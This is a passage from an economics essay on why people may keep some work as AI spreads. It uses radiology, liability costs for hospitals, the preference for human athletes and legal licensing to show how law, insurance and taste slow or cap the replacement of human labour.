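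### Work that people keep by law or by choice

Jones and Tonetti list some work that people will probably do for decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. They present these as tasks that machines can't easily do, but that is only part of the reason people will keep doing them. A licensed electrician might still have to sign for a robot's wiring even if it were perfect, and people might not watch robots play football even if the robots played better than any person.

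Radiology shows how hard it is to separate these reasons. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic has risen by 55 percent, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*. Jones attributes this to weak links, because radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. If machines took over every task in a job, as self-driving cars might for Uber drivers, wages for that job would fall.

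AI Frontiers' account of health care puts more weight on institutions, with "Will we let it?" as the central question. It describes AI as more accurate than most radiologists at reading images, yet a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device regulation, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and state boards. Both accounts can be true, because a hospital may need radiologists to advise surgeons and also be unable to let AI read scans alone.

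Liability is an obstacle that depends partly on the law and partly on how well AI performs. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan for $50 and an AI does it for $2, but the hospital's insurer charges $60 a scan to cover the AI because nobody knows who would pay for a missed tumour. Using the AI would cost $62 a scan, so the hospital keeps the radiologist. If a few years of good results persuaded the insurer to charge $20, the total would fall to $22 and the hospital would switch, without any change in the law. Better AI can therefore gradually reduce obstacles based on liability, provided that someone lets it build up a record.

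It makes sense to call customers' preference for human work a friction only if it would fade with time. A patient who distrusts a machine's diagnosis today but would accept it after seeing it work for five years delays adoption. But if people will always pay to watch human athletes, no retraining or reform would speed anything up. Jones expects people to go on valuing music, art and sport from other people, and considers this good and meaningful work. Bayesian Investor doubts that growth requires such work. In Restrepo's terms, live sport is a bottleneck only if nothing else can make up for having less of it.

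Legal protection can reduce output most when frictions also keep people from moving into the protected work. Suppose the law reserves 5 percent of all work, measured by cost, for licensed people, and AI does the rest for free. By the formula behind the table, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody else can get a licence, and 72-fold if everyone who lost other work can move into the reserved work and do it as well as those already licensed. Few newcomers would be that good, so the actual increase would be much smaller than 72-fold. Still, a government in this economy could raise output enormously by training and licensing more people, even if AI never improved again.
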